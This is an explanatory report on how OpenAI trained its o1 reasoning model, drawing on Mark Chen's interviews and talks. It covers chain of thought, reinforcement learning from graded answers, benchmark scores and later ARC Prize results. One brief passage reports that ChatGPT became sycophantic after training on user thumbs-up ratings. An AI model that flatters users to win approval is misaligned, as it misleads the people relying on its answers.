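# Mark Chen on OpenAI's o1: training models to reason and letting them think longer

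## Mark Chen and language models before September 2024

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a preview version of its language model o1 on September 12, 2024. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem in writing before answering it. Such models are now called "reasoning models". In *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* (2026), the machine-learning educator Sebastian Raschka wrote that almost every current language model either is a reasoning model or offers a reasoning mode.

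Mark Chen, OpenAI's vice president of research when o1 launched, was one of the people who explained the model to the press. Chen had joined the company in 2018 after working as a quantitative trader, and had led its work on Codex, which writes code, and on the image generator DALL·E. By November 2024 Chen was senior vice president of research. In March 2025 the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) that Chen had become chief research officer.

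When Chen lectured in Taipei two months after o1's launch, the hosts' biography credited him with "leading" o1. OpenAI's official credits are more precise. They list him among seven people under "Leadership", where Jerry Tworek is marked "overall", and again under "Executive Leadership", where Chen is marked "organization". He is not among the 21 "foundational contributors" to o1's reasoning research. So Chen helped lead the work and organize the people doing it, and then explained it in public, but he was not its sole inventor. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), an interview for the Latent Space podcast, he credited OpenAI's bet on reasoning to "Jakub, Ilya" and others who had believed in it early. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever held that post before him.

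### Learning to predict text

Every model in this story starts with pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token of existing text. The program reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single predictions:

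P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The usual measure of error is the average of −log P over all the tokens, where P is the probability the model gave the true next token. The error on a token is about 0.7 if P is one half, and about 4.6 if P is one in a hundred.

Because text covers all kinds of subjects, a program that predicts it well has to pick up grammar, facts and some arithmetic. As developers add parameters, text and computation, the prediction error falls along a smooth, predictable curve, which researchers call a scaling law. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and people found it hard to tell its news stories from human ones. On many standardized exams, GPT-3 scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles of human test-takers, while GPT-4 often scored near the 90th.

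Chen still defends this line of work. In the 2026 interview, he said that scaling laws had held across almost ten orders of magnitude and that he saw no reason for them to stop holding. In the spring before o1's release, he argued that prediction leads to understanding, because a program cannot continue a story well without learning something about plot and character.

However, a few days after the launch, Chen said that the earlier GPT models had learned to be very good at predicting what people had already written down. That is a different aim from being right. People mostly publish the finished solution and leave out the false starts, so the text holds far more answers than working. They also seldom write that they don't know something. In a talk in Taiwan in September 2023, Chen gave this as one reason models state falsehoods with confidence, because they learn to imitate text that proceeds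 to an answer without admitting doubt.

### Writing out the steps

A standard language model spends roughly the same amount of computation on each token, whether the question is easy or hard. Suppose it is asked how many books are left after a library receives 23 boxes of 17 books and lends out 96 books. If the model has to answer immediately, it must do all the arithmetic before producing its first token. If it can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it can write that 20 × 17 = 340, 3 × 17 = 51, 340 + 51 = 391, and 391 − 96 = 295. Each step is easy and becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one.

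Pretraining alone can produce a chain of thought, because some of the text it draws on contains worked solutions. But a model that imitates worked solutions will imitate bad ones too. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a person or program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the model tries the library problem eight times and gets the correct answer, 295, three times, with one point for each correct answer, the average score is 0.375. In one common version of the method, training raises the probability of every token in the three correct attempts, in proportion to the 0.625 by which they beat the average, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other five. This training doesn't require examples of good working, but it does require a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Chen said in the 2026 interview that reinforcement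 learning works least well in fields such as creative writing, where two experts can disagree wildly about the same piece.

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on language models well before o1. To turn GPT models into ChatGPT, its researchers asked people to rank several responses to the same request, trained a second model to imitate those rankings, and used it to reward the kinds of responses people preferred. They mainly wanted to make responses more helpful and less toxic.

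A chain of thought also makes a model use more computation when it answers. This is called test-time compute, as distinct from the training compute that developers use to make the model. Another way to use more test-time compute is to have the model attempt the same question several times, so results for reasoning models often include two scores. The single-try score, written pass@1, is the share of problems a model solves with one attempt each. For the majority-vote score, the tester runs many attempts at each problem and checks only the most common final answer. With 64 attempts, this score is written cons@64, where "cons" is short for consensus.

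The single-try and majority-vote scores can be far apart. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of attempts and its wrong answers scatter over dozens of different values, the right answer will win nearly every vote. But if 45% of attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer will usually win, and adding attempts makes that more certain. So a majority-vote score well above the single-try score means that the model often reaches the right answer but not reliably. Majority voting also takes 64 times as many attempts.

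OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the launch post for o1, gives single-try and majority-vote scores on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time, scored 9.3% on a single try and 13.4% by majority vote (the post's running text puts its average at 12%, without explaining the difference). Voting alone did not make up for how seldom GPT-4o found the answer. o1 scored 74% on a single try and 83% by majority vote.

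### The research Chen listed in Taipei

In late November 2024 Chen gave a lecture, "Teaching GPTs to Reason", at National Taiwan University. MediaTek-NTU Research Center's *【演講公告】邀請OpenAI資深研究副總Mark Chen蒞校演講* (2024) had promised a history of reasoning in language models as well as an account of o1. This report relies on an audience member's notes, *Mark Chen 演講筆記* (2024), for what Chen covered. The notes are terse, mostly in Chinese and in places openly guesswork, so they are good evidence for his topics but not for his wording.

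The history began with prompting. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, then at Google, found that a model gave better answers when they put a few worked examples before the question. The model follows the style of the examples and writes out its own steps. According to the attendee's notes, Chen said this works only in large models, of around 100 billion parameters or more, and that it reduces the "mental load per token". The attendee guessed this meant that a model need not have memorized the answer to every subtraction if it can break the problem into subtractions it has seen often.

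An even simpler trick is to give no examples and tell the model to think step by step. The attendee credited this to Wei too, but it comes from a different paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Chen had gone through the same results in his 2023 talk, where he showed that the wording mattered. Telling the model to feel rather than think did little for accuracy. Researchers then had a model propose variations on the instruction, and the best of these slightly beat the human version.

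Voting came next, in a 2022 paper by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues. The researchers sampled many chains of thought for one question and kept the most common answer, which is the procedure behind the majority-vote score. In 2023 Chen compared this to giving the same problem to a classroom full of students. Voting works because there are usually several sound ways to reach a correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. However, it needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers, so it doesn't work for essays.

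Some mistakes come from asking a language model to do what a calculator does better. In work Chen also listed, Timo Schick and colleagues taught a model to call outside tools mid-sentence. They had the model insert possible calls into ordinary text, ran them, and kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict. Training on those examples taught the model when a call was worth making. The attendee noted arithmetic and counting the letter R in a string as uses. In ReAct, a method from Shunyu Yao and colleagues, the model alternates between writing a line of reasoning and taking an action such as a search. The result of each action goes into the text before the next line.

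OpenAI's own contribution to the list was *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which Hunter Lightman and colleagues published in May 2023. A grader that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a solution that is right by luck, and it can't locate the error in a wrong one. Lightman's team had people label the individual steps of model-written solutions, trained a grader on those labels, and used it to choose the best of many solutions to a math problem. The paper is closer to o1 than the other papers are, in both subject and personnel. Lightman and Sutskever, who both worked on it, are among o1's 21 foundational contributors, as is Wei, who had by then moved to OpenAI.

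The last method on the list is the "tree of thoughts", also from Shunyu Yao and colleagues (the attendee wrote "Tao"), which lets the chain of thought branch. The standard example is a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. Starting with 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. Starting with 13 − 9 leaves 4, 4 and 10, and then 10 − 4 is 6 and 6 × 4 is 24. A single chain of thought that starts with the wrong sum is stuck with it. A tree search has the model propose several first moves, rates how promising each one is, drops the hopeless ones and continues from the rest. Older search algorithms from computer science can guide this process. According to the attendee's summary, Chen cautioned that the method takes a lot of computation, that the choice of search algorithm matters a great deal, and that there may be too many branches.

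Chen presented all this as history, and the attendee's notes don't tie any particular method to o1's training. The entry for o1 is little more than "RL+CoT", reinforcement learning plus chain of thought. Most of the earlier methods got better results from a finished model through clever prompting or repeated runs, whereas that entry suggests training the model to produce better chains. In the question period, someone suggested that language may not be the best medium for thought. Chen agreed that it was a limitation and said that something other than language might come later.

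### RLSlow

By the time of the Taipei lecture, the idea of training models to reason was more than a year old at OpenAI. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), one of the people responsible for it, writes that the first convincing results came in mid-2023 from the "RLSlow" research project. He says these results gave the researchers confidence that they could scale up the training of reasoning models and unlock the ability of pretrained models "to form their own chains of thought". He and a colleague, Szymon (presumably Szymon Sidor, who is on the o1 leadership list), stayed at the office that night. By his account, they thought less about the benchmark numbers or future products than about the sobering prospect of living to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves.

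Pachocki recalled this three years later in an essay about the dangers of advanced AI, and gave no figures for what RLSlow achieved. The Taiwanese financial news site cnyes also dates the breakthrough to 2023, and describes it as a combination of language models, reinforcement learning and test-time compute that improved results in mathematics. Lightman remembered it as one of the most exciting moments of his research career. OpenAI then set up a team under Daniel Selsam to work on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer. The team's work became part of the o1 project.

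Even after a good result, the project still had to win support inside OpenAI. Researchers there had to show evidence of progress to get people and computing power, cnyes reports, and this project was competing with pretraining followed by the kind of tuning that had produced ChatGPT, a method that was clearly still producing gains. Chen recalled in the 2026 interview that colleagues would naturally ask, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" Even with Pachocki and Sutskever behind the idea, Chen said, it took a lot of effort to persuade the whole company. OpenAI released o1-preview a little over a year after the RLSlow results.

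## What Chen said about how o1 was trained, and how well it reasoned

On September 12, 2024, the day o1 launched, Chen told WIRED that the model was learning "to think for itself" instead of imitating the way people think. A few days later he explained this more technically to The Atlantic, which published his remarks that December. He said OpenAI trains the thinking "not through imitation learning", so a reasoning model produces its own thoughts rather than predicting human ones. In the launch interviews he also called o1 "fairly good at reasoning across all domains". Further details of its inner workings were "a competitive research secret".

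### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

Training a model to imitate human reasoning was never very promising, because people publish so little of how they work through problems. At an online OpenAI event on October 3, 2024, Giambattista Parascandolo, who had joined the company in 2021 to work on reasoning, said the solution was to have the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

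OpenAI gave its plainest account of the procedure in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, a livestream on December 6, 2024, advertising a service for customers who wanted to train o1 models further on their own problems. Chen opened it and colleagues explained the method. The model gets a problem and room to think it through. A program called a grader scores the final answer. Training reinforces the lines of thinking that led to correct answers and discourages those that led to wrong ones. The presenters said OpenAI used the same technique to train its own leading models, including the o1 series.

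They demonstrated it on rare genetic diseases. Justin Reese, a computational biologist at Berkeley Lab, and his collaborators had built a training set of about 1,100 cases from hundreds of published case reports. Each case listed a patient's symptoms, the symptoms the patient did not have, and the gene responsible. The model received the symptoms and had to return a ranked list of genes. The grader gave 1 point if the right gene came first, about 0.7 if it came second, and less the further down it was. The test cases involved different genes from the training cases, so memorizing pairs of symptoms and genes would not have helped. After training, o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of o1, put the right gene first in 31% of the test cases, compared with 25% for the full o1 without this training.

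In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned to recognize and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and drop an approach that wasn't working. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman described the first time he saw this. A model got stuck on a math problem, wrote that something was wrong, and stepped back to look for another way. Lightman had doubted that a program that only adds the next token would do that. Brown had been asking how to build such behavior in, and said it emerged almost by itself once the team let the model think for longer. If Brown is right, Chen's phrase "to think for itself" fairly describes at least the backtracking.

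In *OpenAI releases o1, its first model with ‘reasoning’ abilities*, The Verge's report on the launch, Jerry Tworek said that OpenAI had trained o1 with a completely new optimization algorithm and a new dataset made for it, but the company was vague about both. OpenAI did not say which problems o1 had practiced on, whether anything graded the individual steps, or whether the model had started from worked examples written by people.

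Outsiders guessed at the missing details. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, a newsletter post from the week of the launch, proposed that OpenAI had trained graders to score every step, and that o1 also rated several candidate steps while answering a user. This was partly because OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, which suggested extra computation if the model was no bigger than GPT-4o. But an OpenAI representative had already said that o1 was a model and "not a system", which counts against the idea that it rated candidate steps while answering. The post also suggested that OpenAI had paid skilled annotators to write long examples of reasoning for the model's initial training. If so, training began with some imitation, and Chen's statement would be true only of what came afterward.

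### The recipe DeepSeek published

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and a paper on how it trained the model. Chen soon acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The paper is therefore the best public guide to this kind of training, but the details below describe R1, and OpenAI has not confirmed that they apply to o1.

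DeepSeek's first experiment, R1-Zero, comes closest to what Chen described. The researchers took a pretrained model, gave it no worked examples of reasoning, and set it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Simple programs graded its work by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running its code against tests. They also checked that the model had put its reasoning in the right place. *Lecture 5*, from a course on reasoning models, gives a teaching example in which the model must add the primes below 20. The grading program gives a reward of 1 if the final number is 77, without checking the addition.

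Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one, so the mean is 0.25. A correct attempt is 0.75 above the mean and a wrong one 0.25 below it. R1's method then scales these differences by dividing them by the standard deviation of the eight rewards:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

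The standard deviation here is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. As in the library example, an attempt's number applies to every token in it. R1's method also limits how much one update can change the model.

If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so it needs problems it can solve only some of the time. A single success among eight gets +2.65, so rare successes count the most. Because every token in an attempt gets the same credit, a lucky guess or a pointless detour on the way to a right answer is reinforced along with the sound steps.

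All of this is standard reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, calls updating a model on whether its answer is correct "almost the textbook definition" of the field. The hard part was training a language model this way without damaging its other abilities.

R1-Zero's single-try score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its chains of thought grew longer and it began to stop and recheck its work, much as Lightman had seen at OpenAI. So a model can pick up these habits without demonstrations to copy, as Chen said of o1. But the model had already seen many worked solutions in pretraining, so reinforcement learning had something to select from.

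R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model to imitate a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. The researchers also tried grading individual steps and searching through a tree of possible continuations, two methods outsiders suspected o1 used, but reported no success with either at scale. OpenAI may still have used them, but R1 got scores close to o1's without them.

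### The prince and the princess

Chen used a riddle about ages to show WIRED what the training had achieved. A princess is as old as a prince will be at some future time. She will then be twice as old as he was when her age was half the sum of their present ages. How old are they?

Call the princess's present age x and the prince's y, and start from the innermost condition:

- The princess's age was (x + y)/2 at a time (x − y)/2 years ago. The prince was then y − (x − y)/2 = (3y − x)/2.
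- Twice that is 3y − x. The princess will reach that age in 3y − 2x years, when the prince will be 4y − 2x.
- The princess is that old now, so x = 4y − 2x, which gives 3x = 4y.

WIRED gave the answer as 30 for the prince and 40 for the princess. These ages meet the conditions, since five years ago she was 35 and he was 25, and in ten years she will be 50 and he will be 40. But the conditions fix only the ratio of his age to hers, 3 to 4, so any pair in that ratio, such as 15 and 20, also works.

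The riddle suits a model that writes out its steps, because each condition is nested inside the next and it is very hard to solve in one go. But it is weak evidence of original thinking, since riddles of this type have gone around for more than a century and a model trained on the web has probably read many of them. The missing solutions also point to a weakness in training on checked answers. A grader with "30 and 40" in its answer key would give no reward to a model that correctly said the ages can't be determined.

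### Scores on a single try

OpenAI's benchmark results are better evidence of how well o1 reasoned than any one riddle. The table gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o, the o1-preview that users could try in September 2024, and the full o1, which it released in December. The percentages are scores from a single try at each problem. Codeforces is a programming contest site that uses a chess-style rating, and the models' ratings come from simulated contests that allowed ten submissions per problem. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

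| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| – physics questions | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| – chemistry questions | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| – biology questions | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |

UW News and Digital Trends both reported a different AIME result, a jump from 13% to 83%, without mentioning that these were majority-vote scores. OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky gave the same figures at the October event. The gain is large either way, but with one attempt per question, the full o1 scored 74%, and the preview, the only version the public had for almost three months, scored 45%.

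Tests by the research group Epoch AI only partly agree with OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page, the model solved 82% of the hardest problems in a standard math collection, compared with 51% for GPT-4o, and 31% of a set of mock AIME problems, compared with 6% for GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, however, Epoch lists o1-preview at 50% and GPT-4o at 49%. OpenAI's table lists o1-preview at 73%, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. The evidence for o1-preview's gains is therefore stronger in mathematics than in science.

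GPQA is also where the talk of "PhD-level" AI came from. OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to answer the questions, and o1 beat them. The company added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Brown made the same point in the podcast interview. Chen left out this caveat when he opened the December livestream, saying that OpenAI's reinforcement learning algorithms had taken its models from "Advanced High School level to expert PhD level".

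### How general was the reasoning?

One reason to doubt "all domains" is that physics improved by 33 points in the table and biology by fewer than 8. Biology questions probably depend more on knowing facts, which extra thinking doesn't supply. Brown's example was that someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan can think for two years and be no closer to knowing it. The Verge reported that o1 did worse than GPT-4o on factual knowledge about the world. Tworek said the new model hallucinated less, but added, "We can't say we solved hallucinations."

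o1 was also weak at writing. OpenAI had human trainers compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended requests. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and math, but not for some language tasks. El-Kishky said that reasoning didn't help, or even hurt slightly, in personal writing and editing. When asked in the Sequoia Capital interview which criticism of o1 was fair, Lightman said that it was "absolutely not better at everything".

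Two studies from October 2024 looked for traces of imitation in the kinds of problems o1 was supposed to be good at. Tom McCoy, a computational linguist at Yale, and colleagues asked o1-preview to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, so a program that simply followed it would do equally well on all of them. o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely word sequences to 92% on the most likely. It did much better than earlier models and was less affected by rare versions of a task, but it was still biased toward familiar text.

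Researchers at Apple took grade-school math problems and added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and got 185. Clauses like this cut o1-preview's accuracy by 17.5 percentage points and GPT-4o's by about 32. Apple's team concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning. That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers didn't test the altered problems on people, who also tend to assume that a number in a math problem is there to be used. o1-preview also lost only about half as much accuracy as GPT-4o. Like McCoy's result, this one suggests that reinforcement learning had weakened the habits learned in pretraining without removing them.

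Another objection is that the training signal is easy to get only where someone can check the answer. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Atlantic that this was likely to make o1 more narrowly applicable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's researchers partly agreed. Brown thought o1 was so strong in science and mathematics partly because solutions there are hard to find but easier to recognize. When someone at the October event asked why o1 was only good at math, the speakers rejected the premise and pointed to its results on the law school admission test and Advanced Placement exams. But those exams mostly have answer keys too, so the results don't do much to counter Rao's objection.

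Where there is no answer key, developers have to use a substitute, such as user approval, which can reward bad answers. In a podcast from OpenAI (2025), Chen explained how ChatGPT had started flattering users that spring. The company had trained the model to respond in ways that would get more thumbs-up from users, and this signal makes a model sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly".

Since then, the objection about imitation has weakened more than the one about checking. François Chollet, a researcher who designs reasoning tests, told The Atlantic in 2024 that a model like o1 was still limited to reapplying what it knew. That became harder to say of later models. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's solutions, and former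 medalists marked OpenAI's. These models were well beyond o1, and their success can't be attributed to one training method. But the problems were new and required full written proofs, so the models had no published solutions to copy.

Experts can agree on whether a proof is right, but most ordinary professional work can't be checked that way. Developers can have a language model grade work that has no answer key. But language models tend to favor their own output when they act as judges, which is a serious problem for this approach.

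## Thinking time as a second way to scale

"There are now two axes on which we can scale," Chen told The Atlantic for an article published in December 2024. The magazine took these to be training time and running time. A developer could put more time into training a model, as before, or give the model more time for each answer. The second option was timely because several news organizations had just reported that ever-larger pretrained models were no longer getting reliably better.

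OpenAI and Chen have described the two axes differently. In its launch post for o1, OpenAI named reinforcement learning and thinking time. In a January 2025 post on X, Chen named pretraining and reasoning. Together, the posts cover three stages where computation can be used: pretraining, reinforcement learning, and answering. Chen's "reasoning" presumably covers the last two.

### The launch charts

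OpenAI's evidence was a pair of scatter plots. Both have o1's single-try accuracy on the AIME, the high school mathematics exam, on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis is training compute in one and test-time compute in the other. In both, accuracy climbs steadily from left to right, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute instead of adding to it. Roughly,

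accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. Suppose b is 15 and a model scores 20% with one unit of compute. It will need 10 units to reach 35%, 100 to reach 50%, 1,000 to reach 65% and 10,000 to reach 80%. The first 15 points cost 9 extra units and the last 15 cost 9,000.

The line can't stay straight forever, since no model can score above 100%. Such lines also aren't unique to reasoning models. ARC Prize, which runs a machine-reasoning contest, pointed out in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that brute-force search produces similar curves. Ryan Greenblatt had already produced one with GPT-4o before o1 came out. He had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each of the contest's puzzles and kept those that worked on the examples provided. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he found that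 each doubling of the number of candidates added about three percentage points to the score.

ARC Prize also concluded from the charts that if accuracy depends on how long a model thinks, a score means little unless the tester reports the compute used. OpenAI had fixed o1's thinking time at one point on the curve and published no efficiency figures.

### Longer chains and more attempts

Because the launch charts show single-try scores, the extra test-time compute presumably went into longer chains of thought. In a longer chain, the model can build on earlier steps, notice a mistake and start again. But it has to write the tokens one after another, which takes time. Separate attempts can run at the same time, but one attempt can't build on another, and the system needs a way to choose among them at the end.

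OpenAI's best results came from many attempts at each problem. On the AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93%, or 13.9 of the 15 problems, when a scoring program trained by OpenAI ranked 1,000 attempts and picked the best. The last two results differ in both the number of attempts and the way of choosing, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed. The choosing certainly mattered. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so even 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time, but recognizing it would be hard.

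OpenAI's announcement that o1 "places among the top 500 students in the US" rests on the score of 13.9. The system submitted one answer per problem, as a student would, and students also discard drafts, but no student could write 1,000 full solutions in the time allowed. The comparison fairly measures what o1 and its scorer could produce together with a lot of computing power. It doesn't show that someone who asked o1 a question once would get an answer that good.

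Voting also helped much less outside mathematics. It can't supply a fact the model lacks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, voting over 64 attempts raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%. On the biology questions the score fell from 69.2% to 68.4%, a difference small enough to be chance.

OpenAI trained o1 further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high school students. The model competed under the same rules as the contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. It wrote many more programs than it could submit. OpenAI's system chose among them by running them on the contest's public test cases and on tests the model had written, and by using a trained scorer. The model earned 213 points. OpenAI calculated that it would have averaged 156 by submitting programs at random.

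The model scored 213, which put it in the 49th percentile. This is the fairest of OpenAI's comparisons with people because the model had the same hours and submission limit as the human contestants, although a person can't draft hundreds of programs in parallel. The ranking also depends on who is competing. In simulated contests on Codeforces, a site open to anyone, the same model did better than 93% of competitors.

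The model scored 362 points, above the threshold for a gold medal, when it could make 10,000 submissions per problem and the contest's judge, rather than the system, identified the best programs. No contestant gets 10,000 submissions, so this is not a medal-level performance in the ordinary sense. It does mean that the model could write good enough programs and that the system often failed to pick them out when submissions were limited.

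### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet objected that o1 could only reapply what it knew. He had designed a test for this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and the ARC Prize contest grew out of it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorized answers are of little use. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles in the original version.

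At first the results supported Chollet. On the 400 public puzzles, ARC Prize measured 21.2% for o1-preview and 9% for GPT-4o. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, scored 21% and took 0.3 minutes per puzzle, compared with 4.2 for o1-preview. On a smaller private set, o1-preview outscored Claude 18% to 14%. The organizers concluded that o1 had moved from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning", meaning that it did well on problems that called for familiar kinds of steps and struggled when it had to put together new ones.

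On December 20, 2024, two weeks after The Atlantic printed Chollet's objection, ARC Prize announced its results for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. Altman and Chen presented the results with the organizers. On the hidden puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each and 87.5% with 1,024. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that more compute could never have gotten GPT-4 to such scores. He thought o3 had fixed a basic fault of language models, "the inability to recombine knowledge at test time".

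The lower-scoring run, with 6 attempts, cost about $26 per puzzle, and the higher-scoring run, with 1,024, cost $4,560. These figures assume $80 per million tokens, a price ARC Prize later took from a related product. People had done the puzzles for about $5 each. ARC Prize's token counts work out to roughly 56,000 per attempt in both runs, so o3 didn't think any longer per attempt in the expensive run. The 12-point gain came from making about 170 times as many attempts.

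Another reason for caution was that OpenAI had trained this o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version that hadn't trained on them to compare it with. The rules allowed this training, but it made the hidden puzzles less novel to the model. In his June 2026 interview, *OpenAI's Research Playbook*, Chen said that a developer who trains heavily on examples close to a benchmark can get a high score that doesn't reflect how the model does elsewhere, a problem he called "benchmaxing".

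The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less compute behind it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 53% on the original puzzles at medium reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks. That was still almost three times o1-preview's score. But it scored only 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set introduced that March. Each puzzle in that set had been solved by at least two members of the public without training. Raising the effort from low to medium increased the cost from $1.22 to $2.52 per puzzle and gained about one more puzzle out of 120.

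At high effort, o3 often returned no answer. When it did answer, it tended to use more tokens than at medium effort to reach the same answer, and the answers that took longest were more often wrong. Hard puzzles both take longer and go wrong more often, so the longer thinking may not have caused the mistakes, but it did little to make up for whatever o3 lacked.

Later models did much better. By December 2025 the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that four teams in that year's contest had passed 85%, with the top team at 91.25%.

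ARC Prize had meanwhile changed the form of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced small games that come with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them, while the leading models of March 2026 scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the total cost of each run:

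| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the standard setup, more thinking raised the score a lot, apart from occasional dips at low effort, and the gains shrank toward the highest effort levels. With the adapter, more thinking hardly changed the score because it was already close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes leveling off as typical as thinking time increases. In this case, letting the model keep its earlier reasoning helped more than letting it think longer. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% with the adapter in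 November 2026.

These results make Chollet's original objection hard to defend. The games were unfamiliar, and Astra worked out their rules as it played, keeping track of them in its own compact notation. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't call it a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

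The critic Gary Marcus made a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the result impressive but said nobody knew how robust the ability was, and he expected trouble with open-ended tasks. The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra provides some evidence for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the model could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

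ARC Prize is now preparing a fourth version, about inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones. The standard for such work is already high. Faisal reported that the organizers cited the year's AI-produced proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, as products of the same skills that their games test.

### The price of thinking

When o1 launched, Chen told WIRED that the new approach would let OpenAI "ship intelligence cheaper". Less than three months later, OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month subscription, ten times the price of its existing paid plan. It included o1 pro mode, a version of o1 that used more computing power. This version relied on running attempts in parallel, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*.

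The two are compatible, because the price of a given level of ability can fall while the price of the best available rises. Chen made roughly this argument in his January 2025 post, after DeepSeek's R1 had led many people to conclude that good AI no longer needed expensive chips. He congratulated DeepSeek but called the reaction "somewhat overblown", especially about cost. He wrote that with two axes to adjust, a developer can reach a given capability at lower cost.

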